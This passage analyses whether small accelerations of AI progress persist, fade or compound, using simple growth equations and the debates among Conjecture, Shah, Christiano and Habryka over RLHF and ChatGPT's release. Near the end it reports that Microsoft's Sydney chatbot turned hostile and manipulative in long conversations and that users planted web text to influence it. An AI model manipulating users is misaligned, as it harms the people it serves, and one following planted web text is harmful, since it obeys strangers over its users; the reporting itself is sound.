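Even a loop that passes the threshold could soon weaken. AI may be very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and much less good at choosing which research is worth doing. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50 percent efficient, for example, AI can at most double the code's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with progress speeding up until the easy improvements run out.

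A feedback loop below the threshold still makes research faster, but the developer has to keep adding people and chips to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a loop in which sales pay for more chips. They left it out of their calculation, partly because they expect it to be slower. In their model the loops add up, so revenue could help push total feedback past the threshold when research alone falls short.

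### Progress behind a closed gate

Capabilities research can raise the frontier while a release blocker keeps a model off the market. Anthropic published its survey of staff while, by Amodei's account, it was holding back Mythos. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with its own researchers that month at making decisions about AI research. The model did better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. It could therefore contribute to its successors before most customers had access to it.

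However, a better method earns nothing until the developer sells something, and the research uses up money in the meantime. Anthropic could afford this for a while, but without any sales or new investment, its existing purchase and lease commitments would use up the cash it held in June 2026 in less than two years. At its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, the same cash would cover about 11 years of research computing alone. A smaller developer would have to stop much sooner, unless its investors believed it would eventually be able to release what it had built.

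## Whether a gain in time lasts, fades or grows

A developer that finishes its next model 20 days early may also finish the one after that 20 days early, in which case the gain is a one-time shift. If the later model is only five days early, the gain is fading, and if it is 40 days early, the gain is compounding. Most of the gains worked out so far apply only to the next model. Predicting when AI will reach a much higher level, several models later, also requires knowing whether those gains last, fade or grow.

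### A small push on an exponential

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that small gains compound. It objected to safety researchers who advance capabilities and say that others would soon have done the same work anyway, and it gave Paul Christiano's defense of RLHF as an example. It argued that progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exhausted the current direction, and that even a small step up an exponential has large consequences later. In its graph of two rising curves, the one that started slightly higher reached the level of the first "lethal" AGI much sooner.

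In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, replied that exponentials don't behave like this. If capability *C* follows

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*,

with *k* constant, then "there is nothing to be gained by thinking about compounding". It is enough to estimate how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. Every later milestone arrives earlier by that amount and no more.

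Suppose capability doubles every year, and a discovery raises it by 19 percent overnight. The discovery saves three months, because the field would have needed that long to make the same gain without it. Ten years later, capability is still 19 percent higher than it would have been. The absolute gap has grown about a thousandfold, but a 19 percent lead is still three months of progress.

Shah also pointed out that the "small increase" in Conjecture's graph brought catastrophe closer by a third to a half of all the time left. He thought an effect that large would require a training method that gets GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing power. Richard Korzekwa, the director of AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress, noted that the higher curve was about twice as high as the lower one when it reached AGI. If both have the same doubling time, the increase was a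 full doubling of progress at once.

Andrea Miotti, replying for Conjecture (*All of Andrea_Miotti's Comments + Replies*), said that the graph was only meant to aid intuition, and gave an example. If a discovery brings in $2 billion of extra investment now, and this grows by 20 percent a year, the total in ten years will be higher by much more than $2 billion.

That is true, but it doesn't increase the time gain. Suppose total investment is $100 billion and also grows by 20 percent a year. The extra $2 billion puts it 2 percent ahead, or 40 days. After ten years the difference has grown to $12.4 billion and the total to $619 billion, so investment is still 2 percent and 40 days ahead. A discovery that brings in $2 billion only in the tenth year gains about six days. Earlier discoveries therefore gain more days if each adds a fixed sum of money, but not if each adds a fixed percentage. Shah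 asked Miotti why the discovery should have the same dollar value at both dates, which seems the right question.

Miotti had a better argument about measurement. People may think an action is small and find out only later that it brought progress forward by a year. This is a good reason to estimate the initial gain carefully, but not to multiply the estimate afterwards. Conjecture also warned that the accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own as small. They would, but a hundred researchers who each gain one day gain at most a hundred days in total.

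### Speed that depends on the road or on the clock

One commenter accepted Shah's point about exponentials but suspected that gains might compound if growth were faster than exponential, and thought it would be interesting to work out a quantitative model. A fairly simple one will do. Let

d*C*/d*t* = *f*(*C*) × *h*(*t*).

Here *f*(*C*) covers everything about the pace of progress that depends on how capable AI already is, such as how much models help researchers and how hard the next improvement is. The other factor, *h*(*t*), covers inputs that grow over time regardless of how capable AI is, such as chip factories already under construction and students already in training.

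Dividing by *f*(*C*) and integrating shows that reaching a given level takes a fixed amount of work, and that the field does *h*(*t*) units of it per day. A jump worth *D* days at time *t*₀ saves about *D* × *h*(*t*₀) units. If the field would otherwise have reached a milestone at time *T*, when it does *h*(*T*) units a day, the time saved there is

time gain at *T* ≈ *D* × *h*(*t*₀)/*h*(*T*).

For example, if the first ten kilometers of a road are so rough that they take a traveler two hours to walk, a lift over that stretch brings the traveler to every later town two hours earlier. The gain is smaller if the road is good and the traveler is slow only because the buses don't run until noon. Walking covers 5 kilometers an hour and the bus 50, so a ten-kilometer lift in the morning saves two hours of walking but brings the traveler to a distant town by bus only 12 minutes earlier.

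If *h* is constant, the gain stays at *D* days forever for any *f*. That includes exponential growth, the S-curve in Conjecture's post, and growth so fast that the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. A jump worth 30 days brings that date forward by 30 days. The commenter's suspicion was wrong, at least for a single jump when nothing depends on the calendar.

If *h* doubles every year, a 30-day gain shrinks to about 15 days after one year and 7.5 after two. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If capacity kept growing at that rate regardless of AI progress, and the pace of progress rose in proportion to capacity, a 30-day gain would shrink to about 12 days after one year and to between four and five after two. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Developers order more chips because their models sell well, and doubling the chips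 probably doesn't double the pace.

A single jump can also save more time if calendar inputs fall. If a law or a shortage permanently halved them, the same 30-day gain would become 60 days, because the field would need twice as long to do the work that the jump had saved.

### Half a year for a year

Christiano thought that gains fade. In his comments on the post, he guessed that if AI looked as good today as it otherwise would in a year's time, overall timelines would shorten by about half a year. Investment, computing power, the training of new people and the building of products also drive progress. Better-looking AI speeds these up, but by less than a year, because they take time. (He added that if a year close to the end is worth twice as much for safety as a year now, losing a year and getting half of one back breaks even.)

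If a year gained now brings the milestone forward by half a year, as guessed, then the equation above implies that the calendar inputs roughly double before the milestone. If they doubled again, the same year would bring a later milestone forward by a quarter of a year, so the guess can hold only for milestones at a certain distance.

Another of Christiano's guesses gives some idea of that distance. He thought that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010 instead of 2020, the world might have reached the capabilities of early 2023 in 2018, shrinking the ten-year gain to five. The field would have spent eight years on progress that actually took about three, partly because it would already have made the easy improvements and moved on to larger training runs. For the equation to give this result, the calendar inputs would have to double about every five years, so a year gained in 2023 would be worth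 half a year in about 2028 or 2029. Both numbers are Christiano's guesses, so their agreement shows only that he was consistent and that he expected gains to fade much more slowly than they would with yearly doubling.

Conjecture answered that visible progress attracts investment. Miotti argued that when models become more impressive and useful, attention and money flow into the field, and the earlier this happens, the sooner the large effects come. The simple equation can account for this only if investment reacts immediately, but raising money, ordering chips and training staff take time.

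Even so, the time saved by a single jump in capability should not grow. A second world that was 30 days ahead in every respect, including models, chips, staff and funding, would reach every milestone 30 days earlier than the first. A discovery that let the first world catch up in models would still leave it behind in everything else. As long as more of one input never slows the others down, the first world can't overtake the second, so the discovery brings its later milestones forward by at most 30 days.

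A small example shows how much could be left. Let capability grow in proportion to investment *I*, and investment in proportion to capability:

d*C*/d*t* = *aI* and d*I*/d*t* = *bC*.

Suppose capability and investment both grow 2.7-fold a year. A jump in capability worth 30 days is then worth 17 days after one year and 15 in the long run. The gain settles at exactly half its original size for any positive *a* and *b*, because the jump puts only capability ahead, and investment catches up only as capability's lead shrinks. With three links, in which models bring in money, money buys chips and chips improve models, a third would remain. The equations are far too simple to trust the exact fractions, but they show that a gain can shrink for a while and then hold steady, even though investors respond to progress.

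A single jump could still compound if investors responded to surprise as well as to the level of capability. A model that suddenly looks a year better may attract more money than the same improvement spread over a year, as many people think happened with ChatGPT. Funding would then be more than a year ahead of its old schedule, which could move capability further ahead too. This seems the most promising way to defend Conjecture's claim, but it depends on how investors react and doesn't follow from exponential growth alone.

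Real training runs also start on particular dates, so actual gains are more uneven than the equations imply. A gain of 20 days on the current run may disappear if the next run has to wait for a data center that opens on 1 March. The same gain may save months if it lets the developer finish just before its chips go to another project.

### Overhangs and methods found early

An overhang is unused potential that allows faster progress later. Christiano feared that avoiding RLHF would create one. People would underestimate AI systems for longer, and progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. On this view, someone who reveals what existing models can do speeds up progress now but uses up some of the progress that would have come later.

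Conjecture replied that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said that for a few years only a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game run on a language model, knew about the method, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano doubted this. He thought the method became popular when models became good enough to use it, around the time of Google's large PaLM model, and that developers had often discussed it internally before then. He estimated that any delay had almost no effect on timelines. Miotti answered that several sources traced the idea to AI Dungeon, and that many groups trained their models on it once it was public.

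They disagreed about the history, but even on Conjecture's account the lasting effect may be small. Suppose a method makes training 25 percent more efficient, and somebody finds it half a year before anyone else would have. If capability triples every year, the frontier is about 74 days ahead during that half-year. After that, others would have found the method anyway. If growth is exponential and calendar inputs are constant, progress from then on is the same as it would have been without the early discovery, and the time gain is zero.

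If capability grows exponentially, a early gain has no lasting effect once others would have caught up, which is a problem for Conjecture's argument that doing something like RLHF slightly early has large consequences. Growth has to be faster than exponential for any of the gain to last. If d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², for example, having the method for 182 extra days leaves the frontier permanently 36 days ahead, because the extra capability speeds up the field during that half-year and the field keeps the progress it has made. Models that help to build their successors could produce this kind of growth, so an early discovery may matter more now than it did in 2023.

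The commenter who had asked about faster growth also listed three conditions that must hold for closing an overhang to be clearly good. First, somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway. Second, closing it early must have no further effect on capabilities, which means nobody spends more because of impressive demonstrations or learns anything useful from having longer to experiment with the better system. Third, the overhang can't be the only remaining obstacle to AGI. As an illustration, the commenter imagined that AGI is certain to arrive in *X* years, and that pressing a button delivers half of the remaining research at once but then stops all research for *X*/2 years. Pressing the button doesn't change when AGI arrives.

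These are also the conditions under which a time gain fades to nothing, and they are hard to meet. Releasing an impressive model early usually attracts some investors and teaches the developer's engineers something, so some of the gain should survive, though perhaps not much.

### What happened after large advances

Korzekwa agreed with Christiano's guess that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, but saw reasons for caution in unpublished work at AI Impacts that compared two simple accounts of how technologies improve.

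In one account, an underlying trend depends only on time. The quality of the technology at time *t* comes from a random distribution centered on

*G*₀ × exp(*At*),

where *G*₀ is the starting level and *A* the growth rate. An unusually good machine this year says nothing about the machines of ten years from now, except that it may change one's estimate of the trend. The time gain from a large advance fades completely, because the trend catches up with it.

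In the other account, progress has no trend to return to. Advances arrive at random, and each improves the technology by a random amount. A large advance therefore leaves less to do before the technology reaches any later level. If each advance is a percentage improvement and the average pace stays the same, the result is a one-time gain in time that neither fades nor grows.

Korzekwa reported that, in the group's data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later fractional rate of progress. If so, single gains neither fade nor compound, as Shah's equation predicts. However, he appears to contradict that finding in the preceding sentence of his comment, where he reports no evidence that the size of an advance was *independent* of the time since the last one. He probably meant "dependent", since he offered the result as a reason to doubt that fast progress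 is followed by slow progress.

Korzekwa called the work "super preliminary". The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group had done no rigorous statistics. It had chosen the two accounts because many people seemed to hold something like them and because they were easy to check. Most of the technologies were still improving exponentially, so the result may not apply to technologies approaching the flat part of an S-curve. Korzekwa favored an account in which researchers draw advances from a limited stock, so that a large advance leaves fewer to find. The group did not test this account because progress in its data was not slowing down.

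The finding is some evidence against complete fading. It is much weaker evidence against Christiano's version, since the loss of half a gain could easily go undetected in a small dataset. It also doesn't show what caused the advances. If a large advance followed a surge of funding that then continued, the funding might have kept progress steady even though the next improvements had become harder.

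### Ideas that become harder to find

Economists have studied much the same question for whole economies. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones started from the observation that rich countries employed far more researchers than they had a few decades earlier, yet their growth had not sped up. He proposed an equation of the form

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^φ,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers and δ a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new research. Earlier models had assumed that φ equals 1, so that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. Jones argued that it must be below 1. If the number of researchers grows at rate *n*, technology then grows in the long run at the rate

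*g* = λ*n*/(1 − φ).

In semi-endogenous growth models, research produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers increases, which the models take as given.

Jones's equation is a special case of the one above, with *f* = *A*^φ and *h* = δ*L*^λ. The time gain from a single discovery therefore shrinks at the rate λ*n*. If researchers don't get in each other's way and their number doubles every year, a gain of 30 days again shrinks to 15 days after one year and 7.5 after two.

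Estimates for AI suggest that a gain in time fades even faster. Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, which fits, for example, λ = 1 and φ = 0 in Jones's terms. If the growth in effort depended only on the date, a gain of 30 days now would shrink to ten days after one year and about three after two.

But much of the growth in AI research effort depends on AI progress itself rather than on the passage of time. An AI developer hires researchers and buys chips because its last model succeeded, whereas the number of people in an economy hardly depends on that year's inventions. AI agents also do some of the research now, and better models make better agents. These effects all belong in *f*(*C*), and they slow the fading. In the extreme case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *h* is constant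 and a gain of 30 days remains 30 days. The stronger the feedback from AI to AI research, the more of a single gain lasts, up to the full amount.

### Lasting changes in pace

A gain can grow without surprising investors if an action raises the pace of progress for a sustained period instead of producing a single jump. If a better research tool makes the field 1 percent faster from now on, the field gains about 3.7 days in the first year and 11 days over three years. The gain keeps growing for as long as the tool makes a difference.

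Growing inputs weaken this effect too. With *h* doubling every year, the days gained in the first year lose half their value by the end of the second. The same tool then gains 4.6 days over three years and never more than about five. Jones's model implies the same pattern for a permanent 1 percent increase in the number of researchers. Technology stays permanently ahead of its old path, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change, so the gain in time becomes a one-time shift.

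Cheaper safety monitoring works the same way. If it saves ten days on one training run, it can save another ten on the next. The table is based on one such run a year.

| Action | Calendar inputs | Gain after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump worth 30 days | Constant | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| One jump worth 30 days | Doubling yearly | 15 days | 7.5 days | 3.8 days |
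| Pace 1 percent faster from now on | Constant | 3.7 days | 7.3 days | 11 days |
| Pace 1 percent faster from now on | Doubling yearly | 2.6 days | 3.9 days | 4.6 days |
| Ten days saved on every yearly run | Constant | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Ten days saved on every yearly run | Doubling yearly | 10 days | 15 days | 17.5 days |

The modest saving on every run catches up with the 30-day jump by the third year if inputs stay constant, and overtakes it by the second year if inputs keep doubling.

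### A shorter wait before every release

Deployment unblocking can change the pace for good if it shortens the release lag of every model. Suppose a developer pays for all its research from sales, and sales depend on the best model it has released. With a release lag of *L* years, customers are buying the capability of *L* years ago, so

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*(*t* − *L*).

If capability grows steadily at rate *g*, substituting *C* = exp(*gt*) gives

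*g* = *k* × exp(−*gL*).

With *k* = 2 a year and a lag of six months, *g* is 1.13 a year, and capability grows about 3.1-fold each year. Shortening the lag to three months raises *g* to 1.41 and capability growth to about 4.1-fold a year. Progress is then 24 percent faster, and the developer gains about 71 days every year. After three years it is about seven months ahead.

The effect is much smaller if the developer shortens the lag to three months for only one quarter and then goes back to six. Sales during that quarter depend on a newer model, and the extra income leaves the developer about 19 days ahead in the long run. This gain doesn't grow, whereas a permanent cut to three months gains about 71 days every year under the same assumptions.

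These figures are too high for any real developer, because it takes time to turn revenue into working chips. Anthropic linked its 2026 results to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If another year passes between a sale and the use of the chips it pays for, cutting the release lag from six months to three shortens the total delay only from 18 months to 15. The growth rate then rises from 0.70 to 0.77 a year, making progress about 10 percent faster.

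Outside investment weakens the result further, because it doesn't have to wait for a release. If the share *s* of research depends on released models and the rest depends on what the developer already has, the equation becomes

*g* = *k* × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × exp(−*gL*)].

If half the research depends on sales and there is no delay for chips, cutting the release lag from six months to three raises *g* from 1.48 to 1.66. This 12 percent increase is half the earlier one. If *s* is zero, the release lag makes no difference. *s* is probably closer to zero for a developer with as much cash as Anthropic, and may be closer to one for a small developer without patient investors.

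The model also describes a single developer, and some of the customers it gains may come from its rivals. A safeguard that the whole industry can use is more likely to speed up progress at the frontier.

### Filters, monitors and training methods

In the invented example, the filter brought the next model forward by about five days if the extra sales paid for 5 percent more chips in time. The company keeps those chips, but they become a smaller share of its stock as it buys more. If the stock grows 2.6-fold between yearly runs, the extra chips make up about 2 percent of the next year's total and save about two days on a 100-day run. The year after that, they save less than a day. Even if the days gained on each run carried over in full to later ones, the total gain across all runs would be only about eight days.

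The better training method saved 20 days on the next run. It can also save time on later runs, but only until the company would have found or copied it anyway. With rivals a few months behind, the savings may last for one or two models. A lasting improvement in the tools researchers use for every experiment could save more time, because it helps them find further methods.

A safeguard that works on every later model looks like the better candidate for a compounding gain on the safety side, but it shortens the release lag year after year only if it solves a problem that nobody else would have solved for years. In the example, somebody else would have finished a filter by 1 July. If the company could have reused that filter just as easily, its later releases would have come equally early without the first team, so the team caused only one early release.

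A safeguard also has to keep working as models become more dangerous, and OpenAI's models became more dangerous in cybersecurity within months. A filter that developers have to rebuild for each generation saves time once, or makes later rebuilds slightly quicker. Research on how to monitor any capable model, or how to train one to stay within its instructions, is more likely to carry over. This research takes years, so someone else is also less likely to have finished it soon anyway. A long-running safety program could therefore speed progress more than a discovery that saves 20 days on a single run, even if the program doesn't help with the next model.

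## The dispute over RLHF and the release of ChatGPT

RLHF has drawn more accusations of speeding up AI than any other safety research. After years of research, it was used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. In early 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Paul Christiano each guessed how many weeks sooner advanced AI would arrive because of that release. Habryka's figures were four to eight times as high as Christiano's. The two men disagreed even more about how much of the effect was due to RLHF.

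### From safety research to product

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. If asked a question, it may produce a list of similar questions, because many web pages contain such lists. One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers. Another is RLHF, in which people rate the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings.

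*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes how RLHF reached customers. Christiano started working on it at OpenAI in 2017 as a first step towards harder techniques, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so he wanted to show that the simple version worked. A trial on language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished a first version in 2019, and Christiano then took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for production. Ryan Lowe led the group that put it into OpenAI's products, and this work led to InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions.

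Habryka held that this work had cleared a release blocker for commercial chatbots. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that developers could not control them finely enough, for example to stop them from saying controversial things. RLHF lets developers train for anything people can rate, whereas good examples for supervised fine-tuning are much harder to produce. Christiano thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the underlying models were far weaker.

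### Ten billion dollars

In his post, published about two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious faults. This confused Habryka, who thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and the hugely successful ChatGPT. His best guess was that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of investment, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

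Habryka expected most of the extra money to come from Google's internal budget and from investors in the rest of the industry. This money is separate from the $10 billion deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, which MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) mentions.

Christiano called the figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had made such an impression because people had underestimated language models, and that they would soon have noticed their mistake anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also doubted that credit on this scale made sense, since one could just as well credit billions of dollars to OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders or the invention of transformers, and the sum would far exceed the total investment. He preferred to ask how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long.

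To explain his estimate, Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organizations and the rest spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total might vary by 50 percent from year to year, and that perhaps half of that variation depended on which products took off. That half came to $50 billion to $125 billion, so ChatGPT had to account for 8 to 20 percent of it to be responsible for $10 billion of investment.

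One commenter thought the total was inflated. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, and each new employee cost $900,000 including equipment, each company would have to hire about 55,000 people, when it had only 100,000 to 200,000 already. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives a total of $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7 percent.

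Other replies defended Habryka's way of assigning credit. When independent influences cause investment to vary, the squares of their sizes add up, not the sizes themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred influences of $10 billion each could account for that, because 100 × 10² = 100². Influences that depend on each other can add up to even more. For example, if neither of two founders would have started a company alone, each can truthfully claim that the company wouldn't exist without them.

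Once Christiano saw how broad a total Habryka had in mind, he was willing to accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent, but he thought this would bring AGI forward by only a week or two. Habryka, who counted effects besides the money, estimated two to four months. When Reuters reported that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50 percent, without specifying whether he meant the money or the time.

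| What brings AGI forward | Whose guess | Time gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 percent more AI investment | Christiano | 1 to 2 weeks |
| The same increase for a single year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

### Where the extra weeks come from

A simple calculation comes close to Christiano's figures, though he didn't publish one himself. Suppose AI investment doubles every year. A lasting increase of 2 to 5 percent then puts investment 10 to 26 days ahead of schedule. If AI progress moves forward by only half as much, because trained people and chip factories don't arrive any sooner, it gains 5 to 13 days. If the increase lasts only one year, it pays for 7 to 18 extra days of work at that year's pace. On the same assumption, that work produces 4 to 9 days of progress, and this gain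 shrinks later as other inputs grow.

Habryka's largest correction was to multiply the effect of the investment ChatGPT attracted by three to five, because he thought that much of it would go directly toward AGI, unlike most AI investment. This raises Christiano's one to two weeks to three to ten weeks. The correction seems reasonable in principle, because a total of $200 billion to $500 billion has to include a great deal of spending that hardly affects frontier models, and $10 billion spent on those models would be a much larger share of the spending that does. But many of the startups that ChatGPT inspired build applications on other companies' models, and Habryka's rough guess was that a dollar spent on applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. The multiplier therefore depends on how the $10 billion was divided between applications and AGI research,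 which neither Habryka nor Christiano knew.

Rivalry between Google and Microsoft accounts for much of the remaining difference. Habryka saw a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between them. Even a small chance of a large effect can matter, since a 10 percent chance of a 50-week gain, for instance, adds five weeks to the average. He also expected the initial investment to attract more, and he feared that AI would be much harder to regulate if both companies were committed to it.

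This rivalry may have depended less on ChatGPT than Habryka assumed. Microsoft was already working to build OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, when ChatGPT came out, according to a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report. Google would probably have faced a rival chatbot within months even without ChatGPT. One commenter suggested that very large companies might welcome regulation that hurts smaller competitors, even if it slows the whole field. If so, a race between giants could also slow progress.

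They also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the RLHF work. Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities lab had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He also remembered that people who worked on RLHF used to defend it by arguing that nobody else would do it. His complaint is fair, because the same assumption about whether others would have done the work has to apply to both its benefits and its harms.

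Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that developing it early was useful because it let harder work start sooner. He argued that without his group, others would have developed it once it mattered commercially. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

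### Training, free access and a stronger model

The estimates in weeks are for the release of ChatGPT, which differed from the original GPT-3 not only in having RLHF but also in having a stronger underlying model and a chat window that anyone could use for free. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. If so, RLHF accounts for almost none of even the one to four weeks he estimated.

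Two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, allow a rough comparison. Both were versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, partly on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement.

Users disagreed about how much the models improved after 002. One commenter, who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a big jump in quality from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. The big jump can't be due to full RLHF, but it reflects both a stronger model and training to follow instructions. Another commenter had tested 002 on dialogue several times and been unimpressed, then found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between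 002 and 003, so comparing those two models doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either.

Comparing typical quality may miss RLHF's effect on release decisions. A commenter who claimed no special knowledge guessed that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. This seems to be the best version of Habryka's case. A large company that fears a scandal might refuse to release a chatbot without RLHF, even if a user who asks for five answers and keeps the best one would hardly notice the difference.

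Free access also mattered. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 models since at least March 2022, but those models caused far less excitement than ChatGPT did that winter. One commenter thought that journalists and investors would have been about as impressed by a free chatbot based on imitation and clever prompts. That is plausible. But the March models also lacked ChatGPT's training in conversation, so their modest reception doesn't show how much the free chat window contributed.

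Habryka believed that the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT had increased investment much more than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. The stronger model may still have been important, because a polite but less capable chatbot would not have gained 100 million users in two months. If ChatGPT needed the better model, the RLHF training and the free website to succeed, the loss of any one would have removed most of the effect, so dividing the weeks among them makes little sense.

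### Microsoft's Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, internally named Sydney, that provided an unplanned test. In long conversations it could become hostile and manipulative, and it often repeated itself. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, suggested in a comment that Microsoft had released a more advanced OpenAI model without RLHF to get ahead of Google. Willison recommended the comment to his readers in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*.

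The evidence was indirect. Microsoft had launched Sydney less than three months after ChatGPT, and an engineer in a hurry would choose easy supervised fine-tuning over RLHF, which is complicated and unstable. Microsoft's most detailed account of the training described classifiers and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was an early version of GPT-4, which supports part of Branwen's theory.

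Habryka took Sydney as evidence for his side. It had a chat interface and a stronger underlying model than ChatGPT, so if Branwen was right, RLHF was the main thing it lacked. Habryka called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF was what made such a product sellable.

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not repeat themselves as Sydney did, even though neither had RLHF. Habryka thought this plausible but was skeptical, and offered to bet that if Microsoft used only more supervised training, Sydney would keep failing in much worse ways than ChatGPT. Sydney also read live search results, and some users planted text on the web to influence it. ChatGPT did not have that weakness at the time, so the two products differed in more than their training.

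The lack of RLHF did not block Microsoft's release of Sydney. According to the *Journal*, OpenAI had warned that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate and bizarre answers, but Microsoft released it anyway. When the trouble started, the company kept the product online with a crude workaround, limiting use, at one point to five exchanges per conversation and 50 requests a day.

But Microsoft may have relied on the workaround alone for only a few weeks. On 1 March 2023 one of its managers listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among the changes in a new version. If Microsoft did turn to RLHF that quickly, it could do so because OpenAI had spent years developing the method. Without that work, Bing would probably still have had a chatbot in February 2023, but it might have had to end every conversation after a few minutes.

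### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had also trained a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but chose not to release it. Christiano brought this up in a separate exchange with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had charged that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT was instrumental in making ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have. He said this was making Google much more competitive in AI and sending many billions of dollars into AGI projects.

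Christiano replied that the excitement came from the way OpenAI had released ChatGPT, open to everyone and at the company's expense. Anthropic had built an extremely similar system long before and used it for research with almost no publicity, even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. He thought critics should object to companies deliberately creating hype, not to safety research that makes products more viable. He conceded that OpenAI might not have intended the hype, and Branwen noted that by all accounts nobody there had expected ChatGPT to become so popular.

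Anthropic's example shows that a well-trained chatbot doesn't attract investment while it stays in the laboratory, but not that OpenAI would have released ChatGPT without RLHF. If RLHF helped make OpenAI willing to release it, Hendrycks was right that the safety research contributed, and Christiano was right that the publicity then attracted the investment.

In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

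Anthropic's chatbot may have started the race even though it was unreleased. *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, cites people familiar with the events. They said that rumors of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and that Sam Altman told his staff to get a competing chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later. It had previously considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

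### How much earlier was ChatGPT?

If this account is right, RLHF was not holding up the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Lowe's team had already put the method into OpenAI's products, and in Patel (2024), *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Schulman recalls that the company had instruction-following models before ChatGPT. The release date depended on a decision Altman made in response to a rival. RLHF, which had been ready for some time, helped make a two-week schedule possible.

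The report also supports Christiano's view that something like ChatGPT would soon have appeared anyway. Some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant" before the rumors arrived, and Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Had OpenAI waited until March, it would have released its chatbot 13 to 17 weeks later than it did, about when Christiano thought people would have noticed the progress in any case.

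This makes Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks look too high for the effect of the November release. AI progress would have had to come forward by almost as much time as ChatGPT itself did, even though researchers were already training stronger models, including GPT-4, and chip makers' plans did not depend on a chatbot. One to four weeks seems more realistic. But OpenAI had only considered the March date, and it might have waited longer. Habryka's estimate is easier to defend if the comparison is with a world in which no company releases a good free chatbot for a year or more.

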